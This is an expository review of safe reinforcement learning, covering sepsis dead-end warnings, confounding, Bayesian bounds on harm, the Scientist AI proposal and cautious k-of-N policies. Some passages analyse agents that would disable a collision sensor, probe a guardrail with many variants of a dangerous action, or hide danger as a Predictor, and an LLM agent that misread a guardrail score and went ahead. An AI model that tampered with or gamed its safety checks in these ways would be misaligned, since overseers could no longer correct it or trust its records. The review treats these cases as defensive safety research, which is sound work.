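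Fatemi and colleagues also examined 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, all with records long enough to show what happened around their first flag. The two groups had similar values before the flag. These values began to fall four to eight hours before it, while doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply, and the groups diverged afterwards. The networks also rated the doctors' treatments well below the five best available. Fatemi and colleagues infer that the choice of treatment may contribute to dead-ends. But the values were similar partly because of how they selected the patients, since nobody in either group had crossed a threshold before the first flag. Doses may have risen simply because doctors give more drugs to patients who are getting worse.

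A death in the records may also follow a decision to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count the last entry before an imminent death as the end, even if doctors had just withdrawn life support. They publish clinical notes on three patients who died. In each case, the staff or family were considering comfort care only or had chosen it. The networks may therefore partly learn to recognize when people are about to stop treatment.

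### Earlier warnings from worst-case estimates

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) made two changes to the method. Its networks learn a distribution of outcomes for each treatment, and the flag depends on the average of the worst outcomes (the conditional value at risk) instead of the overall average. It also added a conservative penalty, like the one in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic, that makes treatments missing from the data look more dangerous.

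They tested the new version on 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. It raised its first flag 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. They also measured how well each method separated patients who died from survivors across many thresholds, using the area under the ROC curve:

| Version | Without conservative penalty | With conservative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.663 | 0.769 |
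| Worst outcomes | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Either change alone brings most of the improvement, and adding the worst-case estimate to the penalty gains only another 0.02.

The small gain makes sense because death is a yes-or-no outcome. If a treatment carries a 5% risk of death, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so the worst-case danger is 0.50. At a risk of 10% or more, it is 1. For exact distributions, the worst-case estimate is ten times the risk, capped at 1, so a lower threshold on the ordinary risk would flag the same patients. Any further benefit has to come from how the networks learn.

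The 10-hour figure should also be treated with some caution. Killian and colleagues found that flags came earlier by a similar amount for survivors, so some false alarms came earlier too. The timing comparison used one set of thresholds for each method and didn't match the methods' false-alarm rates. The area under the curve does account for false alarms, but it only measures whether a patient ever gets a flag. A doctor would need to know how much earlier the warning comes at the same false-alarm rate.

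### Separating ignorance from chance in dosing advice

The worst-case estimate describes bad luck and doesn't measure how little the program knows about a treatment. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Their agent learns several quantiles of the return, such as the level that it exceeds half the time, and considers many plausible sets of network weights θ. If yᵢ is the estimate of quantile i, the two variances are:

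epistemic = average over i of [variance of yᵢ over θ]

aleatoric = variance over i of [average of yᵢ over θ]

This is the same split that *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* uses for ensembles of distributional critics.

They first checked the method in two small grid worlds. In a 7-by-7 grid without randomness, they kept only 1% of the experience from the central cell, and epistemic uncertainty was high in that cell. In a 2-by-6 grid beside a cliff, wind pushed the agent downwards 20% of the time. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could still do the most damage and fell as the agent approached the goal.

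Festor and colleagues then applied the method to sepsis records based on the AI Clinician's data, with 752 patient states and 25 treatments. This gives 18,800 combinations, many of them rare. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty varied separately across states. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly low for common states and high only for less common ones. They call the work a proof of concept and sketch a screen that would show a doctor the recommended dose, a confidence score based on epistemic uncertainty, and the expected variability based on aleatoric uncertainty.

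They did not test how penalizing either kind of uncertainty would change the agent's advice, but an example shows that the choice between them can matter. Suppose a common dose has an expected score of 60, with a standard deviation of 3 due to ignorance and 30 due to chance. A rare dose has an expected score of 66, with standard deviations of 15 and 20. If the agent subtracts the standard deviation due to ignorance from each expected score, the results are 57 and 51, so it recommends the common dose. If it subtracts the standard deviation due to chance instead, the results are 30 and 46, so it recommends the rare dose.

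Penalizing randomness in outcomes can even make an agent prefer a deadlier treatment. If the score is 1 for survival and 0 for death, a treatment with 50% survival has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with 10% survival has a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting three standard deviations from the average score gives −1.0 and −0.8, so the agent prefers the treatment with 10% survival because its outcome is more predictable. Killian and colleagues' worst-case average avoids this flaw because it falls only when bad outcomes become more likely.

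### When a helpful drug looks dangerous

The main objection to all these methods is that something missing from the records may have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This is called unmeasured confounding. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that reinforcement learning from records assumes there is none, and that this assumption is rarely true. For instance, a doctor's overall impression of a patient may never reach the database.

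Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but doctors at the bedside can see that 100 of them are frail. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for frail patients and from 10% to 5% for the others. Doctors give it to 80 frail patients and 20 of the others:

| | Frail patients | Other patients | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 32 of 80 die | 1 of 20 dies | 33 of 100 |
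| Without the drug | 10 of 20 die | 8 of 80 die | 18 of 100 |

The drug helps both groups, but a program without data on frailty estimates a danger of 0.33 with the drug and 0.18 without it. If these were the final treatment decisions, the drug's estimated danger would exceed Fatemi and colleagues' red threshold of 0.25.

Epistemic uncertainty does not reveal this error. More records of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around the 33%, and the models in an ensemble trained on them would give similar estimates. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors could concentrate on patients with high uncertainty and leave the others to the AI. That would be unsafe if uncertainty is low because the same confounded pattern appears many times in the records.

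In a simulator, the agent could give the drug at random and find the mistake. Researchers who have only records usually use weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends. If the policy would choose a treatment 90% of the time and doctors chose it 30% of the time, the patient's weight in the estimate triples. Ten such decisions multiply it by about 59,000, so the result can depend on a few patients.

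*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* studies a sedative used in intensive care. After reweighting, its 2,531 original patients provided an effective sample of only three, and 274 patients from an external dataset provided eight. Reweighting also doesn't fix confounding, because it uses the same records. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* says that the AI Clinician matched or beat doctors' decisions 98% of the time, but this figure also comes from past records, not from treating patients on its advice.

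### Does a warning need less evidence?

Fatemi and colleagues reply that it takes less knowledge to warn against a treatment than to recommend one. A program can reject a treatment based only on evidence that it usually ends badly, but to find the best treatment, it has to compare every option and everything that could follow from each. With 25 treatments, there are almost 10 million possible sequences of five decisions.

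Fatemi and colleagues support this with a proof that the security condition still holds when estimates for other states are inaccurate, as long as the values of dead-ends are correct, no value is above zero, and no estimate is higher than the next Bellman update would make it. In a table that starts every value at −1, the program therefore has far less to learn than if it had to find the best policy. But every treatment missing from the records would then look fatal. They also acknowledge that neural networks may break the third condition by overestimating values.

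The argument is convincing when the problem is a lack of data, but not when it is confounding, because the program in the example above would warn against a drug that helps everyone. Avoiding a treatment also means choosing one of the other 24, and giving no vasopressor may be deadlier. Using a flag to prompt a doctor to look again at the patient is easier to justify than using it to remove a treatment from the list. Both dead-end papers say that doctors should never use the flags alone to deny treatment, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

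### Validation in 2025 and 2026

Both dead-end studies tested their methods only on records from the same Boston hospital. Killian and colleagues used newer records than Fatemi and colleagues did, but some of the years overlap.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a model for steroid doses on MIMIC-IV and validated it on a separate database, eICU. Testing on a second database can show that a model fits only one hospital's practices, but it can't rule out confounding, because doctors elsewhere may also give more steroids to sicker patients. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, warn that earlier studies often risked overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations, and propose a standard procedure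 to reduce both problems.

Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is a protocol for passively evaluating the AI Clinician in working hospitals. A follow-up study runs the system in real time in intensive care. Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists 64 participants, including senior doctors who evaluate the system. Syfrah's copy describes the study as prospective and observational, at two London hospital trusts. The study can show whether doctors find the advice sensible, but it is too small to measure a difference in deaths, and it doesn't assign patients at random to care with or without the program. Random assignment would deal with confounding, because a doctor's impression of the patient would no longer determine who gets which treatment.

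## Bounding the probability of harm with a Bayesian posterior

The sepsis networks estimated a danger for each treatment, but the true danger could have been higher than the estimate. A Bayesian agent can calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds with a stated confidence, if its assumptions are right. The calculation is easiest to follow in a small world, where the agent can count how often each outcome followed each action.

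### Counting transitions

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that explores a grid with unsafe cells. The agent can see which nearby cells are unsafe, but it doesn't know at first where its actions will take it. For each action in each state, it keeps one count per possible next state. The designer chooses the starting counts, which form the prior, and the agent adds 1 to the matching count after every move. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities.

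If k is the count for one next state and K is the total for that action, the agent's belief about the probability of reaching that state has this mean and variance:

mean = k / K

variance = k · (K − k) / (K² · (K + 1))

Suppose the delivery robot can turn left or right at a doorway, and either turn ends safely or in a collision. Its counts are 19 safe and 1 collision for left, and 190 safe and 10 collisions for right. Both turns have a mean risk of 0.05, but the standard deviation is 0.048 for left and 0.015 for right.

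The agent converts these figures into a risk level Φ that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can be far above its mean:

Φ = mean + standard deviation · √(C / (1 − C))

With probability at least C, the true risk is no higher than Φ. For C = 0.9 the multiplier is 3, so Φ is 0.193 for left and 0.096 for right. A danger limit of 0.10 rules out only the left turn. A designer can also add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean of an ensemble, but here the chosen confidence level determines the multiple. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so Φ errs on the high side. The exact 90% point for the left turn is 0.114, which is still above the limit.

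To estimate risks several steps ahead, the agent works backwards from the unsafe cells, which have a risk of 1. The risk of an action is the average risk of the next states, assuming the agent then takes the actions it believes are safest. To approximate the variance, the agent calculates how strongly each uncertain transition probability affects the result. Suppose the robot slides onto a ledge with probability 0.5 and then falls off with probability 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean risk is 0.10, and the approximate variance is 0.2² · 0.1² + 0.5² · 0.1² = 0.0029. That gives a standard deviation of 0.054, compared with an exact value of 0.055.

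An ordinary Q-learner supplies the reward values. The agent chooses among the actions whose Φ is within the limit, favouring those with high reward values. If no action is within the limit, the agent enters a "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk, ignoring its uncertainty.

Mitta and colleagues also lower the required confidence C as the agent revisits a state. At C = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, and Φ for the left turn falls to 0.098, so the guardrail accepts it. Lowering C keeps the guardrail from rejecting an action forever when the agent has never had a chance to learn about it. But the robot may have turned right on every visit, and the guardrail would then accept the left turn without any new evidence about it. With more visits, C keeps falling and the rule approaches a limit on mean risk alone.

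### A slippery bridge

The main test was a 20-by-20 grid with a narrow bridge to the goal. A move went in the intended direction 96% of the time and in another random direction otherwise. The agent saw unsafe cells up to two steps away and calculated risks over two steps. Mitta and colleagues tried three priors. The uninformative one had a count of 1 for every next state. The weak one had a count of 12 for the intended direction and 1 for the others, and the accurate one had 96 and 1, which matches the true probabilities when there are five actions. The table gives successful crossings and then entries into unsafe cells, averaged over ten agents:

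| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Five actions | Nine actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 / 54.2 | 299.1 / 173.4 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 / 417.9 | 348.9 / 523.2 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 / 32.1 | 444.7 / 38.9 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 / 0.5 | 17.6 / 14.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 / 14.4 | 391.7 / 15.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 / 1.1 | 430.0 / 2.2 |
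| Ordinary Q-learning | None | 1,500 | 414.6 / 990.5 | 367.9 / 1,119.2 |

With five actions and a limit of 0.01, the agent with the accurate prior failed far more often than the one with the weak prior. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the extended version of the paper, explains why. The weak prior puts the chance of slipping into a particular neighbouring cell at 6.25%, when the true figure is 1%, so the agent using it kept one cell further from danger. The agent with the accurate prior judged the risk correctly, accepted it, and failed in almost 3% of its episodes. Its failure rate could exceed 1% because the limit applied to each decision, and a crossing takes at least 22 moves.

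A strict limit combined with an uninformative prior produced odd behaviour. The first time the agent came near an unsafe cell, every action looked riskier than 1%, so it entered safety mode and picked an action at random. In one run it picked "stay". Nothing bad happened, so staying looked safest from then on, and the agent remained there until it happened to slip away.

The cautious agents clearly did better than Q-learning, which failed in about two thirds of its episodes with five actions. However, the comparisons vary the prior and the limit, and none tests an agent that uses mean risk alone, so they don't show how much the variance contributes.

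A second test used the game Pacman, with one run per setting. An agent that looked two steps ahead was caught in 77 of 311 episodes, and one that looked three steps ahead was caught in 68 of 275. Both runs stopped once the success rate passed 75%, so the failure rates were bound to be about equal, and only the speed of learning differed. Mitta and colleagues note that a longer horizon raises all the risk estimates, so the extra step may have worked as a stricter limit on risk. Q-learning won none of its 1,500 episodes.

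### From counts to theories

Counting works when the world has a few hundred states. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for bounds that hold for much more general beliefs. They define a theory as a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any action in any context, where harm is an event that either happens or doesn't. The agent gives each theory a prior probability and updates it to a posterior with Bayes' theorem.

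Suppose the robot has three theories about the loading bay:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift drivers always look | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Drivers sometimes reverse without looking | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| The floor is too slippery to brake | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The products add up to 0.047, the posterior average probability of harm. If the floor really is slippery, that average is far too low.

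Bengio and colleagues' first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The agent finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, here the slippery floor, and uses that theory's probability of harm, 0.60, as the bound. After enough data, the bound is never below the true probability of harm, because the true theory then has the highest posterior. Any other theory with a product at least as large must therefore have a probability of harm at least as high.

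The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Suppose the floor is slippery, but so far the posteriors are 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. The second theory then has the largest product, so the agent uses a harm probability of 0.06 when the true value is 0.60.

An agent's choices affect what it sees next, so its data are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues instead rely on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. This holds because, when data come from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, its posterior stays at or above 0.005 with at least 95% probability.

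The agent can therefore discard theories whose posterior is very low and take the worst of the rest. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is then:

if α < δ · (prior of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

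The guarantee holds at every step and for every action. In the loading bay, α = 0.2 keeps only the first theory and gives a cautious estimate of 0.01 for the probability of harm, which is lower than the posterior average. With α = 0.1, the second theory stays too, because its share of the first two theories' combined posterior is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, and the estimate rises to 0.06. Any α of 0.05 or less keeps all three theories and gives 0.60. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.005, so the robot has to use the 0.60 estimate and stay out of the bay.

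### Why the true theory needs a non-zero prior

Bayes' theorem multiplies a theory's prior by its likelihood, so a theory that starts at zero stays there whatever the agent observes. If the true theory is excluded in this way, the agent can become almost certain of a false one. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, such as 60% heads and 40% heads. Each head multiplies the odds for the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, a typical difference between the numbers of heads and tails is 10, which turns even odds into odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of one false theory. As the tosses continue, the agent keeps switching between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

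In such a case, low epistemic uncertainty doesn't show that an action is safe. If none of the robot's theories includes forklifts, lowering α can't add them, and the worst remaining theory may still underestimate the probability of harm. The proofs also cover only countable sets of theories. Mitta and colleagues' agent uses a Dirichlet prior, which covers a continuous range and gives each exact set of probabilities a prior probability of zero, so the bounds don't apply to it directly. Other theorems about how beliefs converge cover some continuous cases.

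### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms had ten known features with values of 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features that had a value of 1 for that arm. Individual rewards varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended.

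The threshold was about equal to the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. An arm whose average equalled the threshold exploded half the time, and one whose average was two points lower exploded 2.3% of the time. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, which were also more likely to explode. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety.

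The hidden list had 1,024 possible values, few enough for the agent to calculate every posterior. A guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated danger was above a limit, and the episode ended if it rejected all ten. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and plotted deaths and rewards for different limits:

| Guardrail | Danger estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The actual probability of an explosion | Almost no deaths at low limits, but many at a limit of 0.1 |
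| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Bound for independent data | The theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although the data were not independent |
| Bound for dependent data | The worst theory kept under α | Almost no arms allowed at low α, results close to the posterior average at middling α, and frequent deaths when α was near 1 |

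The agent died under the true theory because it took risks repeatedly. An explosion risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of dying in the episode, so even an agent that knows the true risk is likely to die if the limit per step is too high. A high α let the agent take more risks and, up to a point, earn more reward. With a limit of 0.1 and a high α, early deaths became so common that rewards began to fall again.

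In a separate check, the agent picked arms at random with no guardrail and no deaths. When α was large, the bound for dependent data was at least as high as the true danger far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms whose true chance of exploding was one half, a large α usually gave an underestimate. The high overall rate came from the safer arms. If 95 of 100 actions are nearly harmless, a method can overestimate the danger of all 95, underestimate it for the five dangerous ones, and still succeed 95% of the time.

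### Acting on the average or on the bound

In the bandit, a middling α did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The more complicated calculation therefore brought little benefit, as we should expect. For one decision in which all accidents are equally bad, the average of 0.047 is the probability of an accident given everything the robot knows, including the 5% chance that the floor is slippery. Adding a margin to that average counts the same uncertainty twice. I therefore don't find it evident for a single decision, as Mitta and colleagues do, that an agent can be unsafe if it accepts a lower expected risk with less confidence.

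Repeated use changes the comparison, though not always in favour of caution. Suppose the robot gives an 80% probability to a collision risk of 0.01 per trip on route B and a 20% probability to a risk of 0.21, in line with its five critics. The average is 0.05. Compare this with a route on which the risk is known to be 0.05:

| Over 25 trips | Known risk of 0.05 | Risk of 0.01 or 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
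| Expected collisions | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 72% | 38% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Uncertainty about the collision probability makes it less likely here that the robot collides at all, but much more likely that it collides many times. If only the first accident matters, as in the exploding bandit, the average probability overstates the risk of the uncertain route. If harm accumulates, the uncertain route is more likely to cause extreme harm, although a robot that learns can stop after the first few collisions.

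If 1,000 hospitals each send such a robot out on the same morning, the fleet can't learn from the first collisions in time to prevent the rest. On the known route, about 50 robots collide, and rarely more than 70. On the uncertain route, there is a 20% chance that about 210 collide, because they all rely on the same mistaken theory. The expected number of collisions is again the same for both routes. A cautious bound makes sense if 210 accidents at once are more than four times as bad as 50, for instance because they overwhelm the emergency services.

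Taking the worst theory is only one way to be careful. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes robust methods, which prepare for the worst case in a set, from risk-sensitive methods, which weigh bad outcomes by how likely they are. Rigter warns that robust methods can perform worse in nearly every case to do better in a very unlikely one. Bengio and colleagues' bound uses probabilities only to decide which theories to keep, then takes the worst of those regardless of its probability. A risk-sensitive robot could give extra weight to the morning with 210 collisions without treating it as certain.

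A better argument for the bound is that it can protect against a badly chosen prior. Suppose the designer gave the slippery-floor theory a prior probability ten times too low, so that its weight relative to the other two theories falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The average drops from 0.047 to 0.021, while the bound with α = 0.002 stays at 0.60. But if the designer's error is large enough to push the theory out of the set, the bound falls straight to 0.06.

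A strict enough limit on the posterior average also bounds the true probability of harm. The average is at least the true theory's posterior times the probability of harm under that theory. With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the true probability of harm is therefore at most 200 times the average, with 95% confidence. To keep the true probability below 0.10, the robot would need a limit of 0.0005 on the average, which would also keep the robot out of the bay.

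The bandit experiment can't settle the dispute, because its conditions were ideal for the average. Bengio and colleagues drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the prior was never wrong. Each explosion ended the episode, so harm didn't accumulate, and no two agents shared an error. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the middling values of α, because each list had a prior of about 0.001 and α must be no higher than that for the theorem to guarantee anything. A 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. The average looks good enough for isolated decisions under a prior that people have reason to trust, but the case for a bound is strongest when many decisions depend on one doubtful theory.

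### Too cautious and too expensive

With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every arm. More data doesn't necessarily fix this. If a robot has never entered the loading bay, its records are all consistent with a theory that the loading bay is deadly, so that theory's posterior never falls relative to one that makes the same predictions everywhere else. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. The bandit agent could also end the episode when no arm passed, but stopping a robot in a busy corridor may itself cause an accident.

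Posteriors can be computed exactly only in very small problems. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 theories, 30 give about a billion, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues propose either training a neural network to estimate posteriors in advance, so that each decision is fast, or sampling theories at random. They warn that the set of plausible theories is much harder to approximate than the posterior. The bound depends on improbable theories, which random samples rarely include. To have a 95% chance of drawing a theory with a posterior of 0.005 at least once, the agent needs about 600 samples.

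An agent can also exploit the estimator's errors. If the estimator wrongly passes 1% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 100 variations of a dangerous action has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns which variations pass would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors.

### When the record of harm is wrong

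All of these posteriors depend on a record of what was harmful, and that record can be false. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that are identical except that one defines harm as a collision and the other as a collision that appears in the log. As long as the log is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability.

Suppose the robot's bumper sensor comes loose and a collision goes unrecorded. The first theory predicted a recorded collision and the second predicted an empty log entry, so the false record is evidence for the second theory, which is wrong. An agent that updates on this record becomes more confident that unrecorded collisions don't matter. If the agent seeks reward, it could then benefit from disabling the sensor.

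The cautious bound gives some protection here that the average does not. If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the set until the log first fails. Suppose the theory that counts real collisions as harm also gives sensor tampering a harm probability of 1, but has a posterior of only 0.01. If the other theory gives tampering a harm probability of 0, the average is 0.01, which passes a limit of 0.10. The worst-case figure is 1, so the guardrail blocks the action. This protection covers only the first act of tampering, because once the log has failed, the evidence begins to favour the wrong theory and the guarantee no longer applies.

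### From bounds to the Scientist AI

LawZero, a research organization in Montreal where Bengio works, has since developed the idea into a proposal called the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for the proposal but does not test a working system. The core of the Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor, which learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to cause a specified harm.

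This guardrail applies a conservative threshold to the approximate posterior probability, so it is closer to averaging over theories than to assuming the worst plausible one. It measures how much an action raises the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer. Raising the probability from 0.01% to 0.02% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. The guardrail therefore allows smaller absolute increases in probability when harm is rare than when it is already likely.

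The 2026 paper is mainly concerned with a Predictor that might hide danger systematically. During training, nothing rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The central theorem then has this form:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it a thousandfold, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but they don't measure either.

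Their main reason is that the errors would have to be coordinated. A plan that needs 20 separate underestimates of harm is very unlikely to succeed by accident if each has an independent 1% chance. That protection disappears if the errors share a cause, because one missing fact about forklifts could produce all 20 at once. The argument explicitly excludes honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. It also leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, so it doesn't cover the fleet of robots that share a mistaken theory.

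The proposal addresses part of the problem with false records. The training data would state who claimed what, and the truth of each claim would remain a separate hypothesis. For example, the data would record a staff report of a trip without collisions as "staff reported no collisions". But direct measurements enter as facts, so a loose sensor could still mislead the Predictor if the data treated its lack of signal as a measurement of safety. The proposal only lists requirements for converting raw data into this form.

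Physical tests of related ideas use much simpler methods. For example, Vignola and colleagues required their race car to meet its cost limit under the worst of five learned models, which do not form a posterior.

An agent can misinterpret even a correct estimate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent that was about to file an appeal to restore a video. A guardrail called SafePred returned a risk score of zero and an instruction to generate a safer next action. The agent took the zero as proof that it had met all the conditions for filing and went ahead with its original plan. This is a single case, but an agent could easily make the same mistake with any bound. A figure below the limit means only that the guardrail found no reason to reject the action, so the agent still has to check everything the guardrail didn't assess.

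## Caution without a danger signal

A guardrail can limit the probability of harm only after somebody has defined harm. Fear models, blockers and safety critics also need a definition, because they learn from recorded accidents. An agent that predicts only reward might not need a definition of harm or recorded accidents if it also estimates how uncertain those predictions are. It could value each unfamiliar action at the low end of its plausible rewards. This would favour actions with well-known rewards, which are often the safe ones in an unfamiliar place.

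Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) test this idea in *Learning to Be Cautious*. Their motivating example is a self-driving car encountering snow for the first time. In their experiments, an agent learns from rewards in a familiar environment and then has to act in a new one, where it gets no rewards and can't keep learning.

### An eleventh action

In the simplest task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues call "asking for help", always earns 0.25. The agent isn't told what any action means. After training on 60,000 digits, it sees images of clothing or letters.

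A person shown a boot would probably take the certain 0.25. An agent with a single reward network does so less than 2% of the time, because it estimates the reward of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If even one of the ten unreliable estimates exceeds 0.25, the agent passes over the eleventh action, whose reward is certain.

An ensemble of reward networks can reveal that these guesses are unreliable, but the agent also has to be sure of the reward for the help action. The first version of *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why it would be sure. The reward for help never depends on the image, and training usually favours small weights, so every network learns to ignore the image for this action and output the constant 0.25, even for a boot.

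### The k worst reward functions

The agent turns this disagreement into a policy with k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that Chen and Bowling published in 2012:

1. The designer trains a large ensemble of reward networks on the familiar environment. Here there are 2,000.
2. The program draws N networks from the ensemble and calculates how much reward the current policy would earn according to each.
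3. It keeps the k networks that give the current policy the lowest reward, and averages their reward functions.
4. Under that average, it calculates each action's regret, which is how much more the action would earn than the current policy does.
5. It adds these regrets to the running totals from earlier rounds. The new policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.
6. It repeats the process with newly drawn networks, for 100 rounds in these experiments.

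Suppose N = 5, the image is a boot, and only three actions matter. The policy starts by choosing each a third of the time:

| Network | "Seven" | "Nine" | Help | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

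With k = 1, the program keeps only network 5. The regrets are −0.05 for "seven", −0.05 for "nine" and 0.10 for asking for help, so the next policy always asks for help. Later rounds may move the policy back towards "seven" for a while, but it returns to asking for help because only that action guarantees 0.25 under every network.

With k = 5, the program keeps all five networks. "Seven" has a regret of 0.17 and the other two actions have negative regrets, so the policy answers "seven" and continues to do so. This is ordinary averaging, which ignores disagreement among the networks. Values of k between 1 and N give intermediate degrees of caution. For large N, the method approximates the conditional value at risk, taken over plausible reward functions instead of outcomes. A 1-of-20 policy is optimized for roughly the worst 5% of those functions.

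Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the method approaches the most robust policy, and extend the proof to tasks that never end. But their bound on the error is loose at the scale of the experiments. For eleven actions, 100 rounds and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 1.6, although rewards only range from 0 to 1. Reducing the error bound to 0.05 would require about 108,000 rounds, and more than two million networks if N is 20. In practice, the policies' values levelled off well within 100 rounds.

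### Clothing, letters and missing help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran the algorithm in two ways. It either looked for one policy that does well across all new images, or started afresh for each image. The table shows how often the 1-of-20 policy asked for help:

| Images | One policy for all images | New policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
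| Letters | 6% | 68% |

Single networks asked for help on about 2% of clothing and 1% of letters. The cautious policy guessed mostly at letters such as o and s, which resemble digits. The gap between the columns is large because a network that predicts low rewards for one boot may predict high rewards for the next. Averaged over thousands of images, no network's predictions are especially low, so preparing for the worst network changes little. An agent gets the stronger protection only if it runs the algorithm for its current situation.

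The designer didn't have to label any danger, but the agent's caution also depends on the reward for asking for help. At a reward of 0.5, the cautious policies asked for help with almost all new images. They also asked more often about familiar digits, and the 1-of-20 policy's share of correct answers fell to 92%, from 99% at a reward of 0.1.

Another task has no help action. Answering digit *a* earns a reward of *a* + 1 if correct and loses (*a* + 2)/9 if wrong. Blind guessing loses 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent picks, but a wrong "zero" loses 0.22 and a wrong "nine" loses 1.22. The cautious choice on a strange image is therefore a low digit. A novelty detector could flag the image as strange, but it couldn't identify low digits as safer. The k-of-N policies learned this behavior, choosing lower digits as k/N fell.

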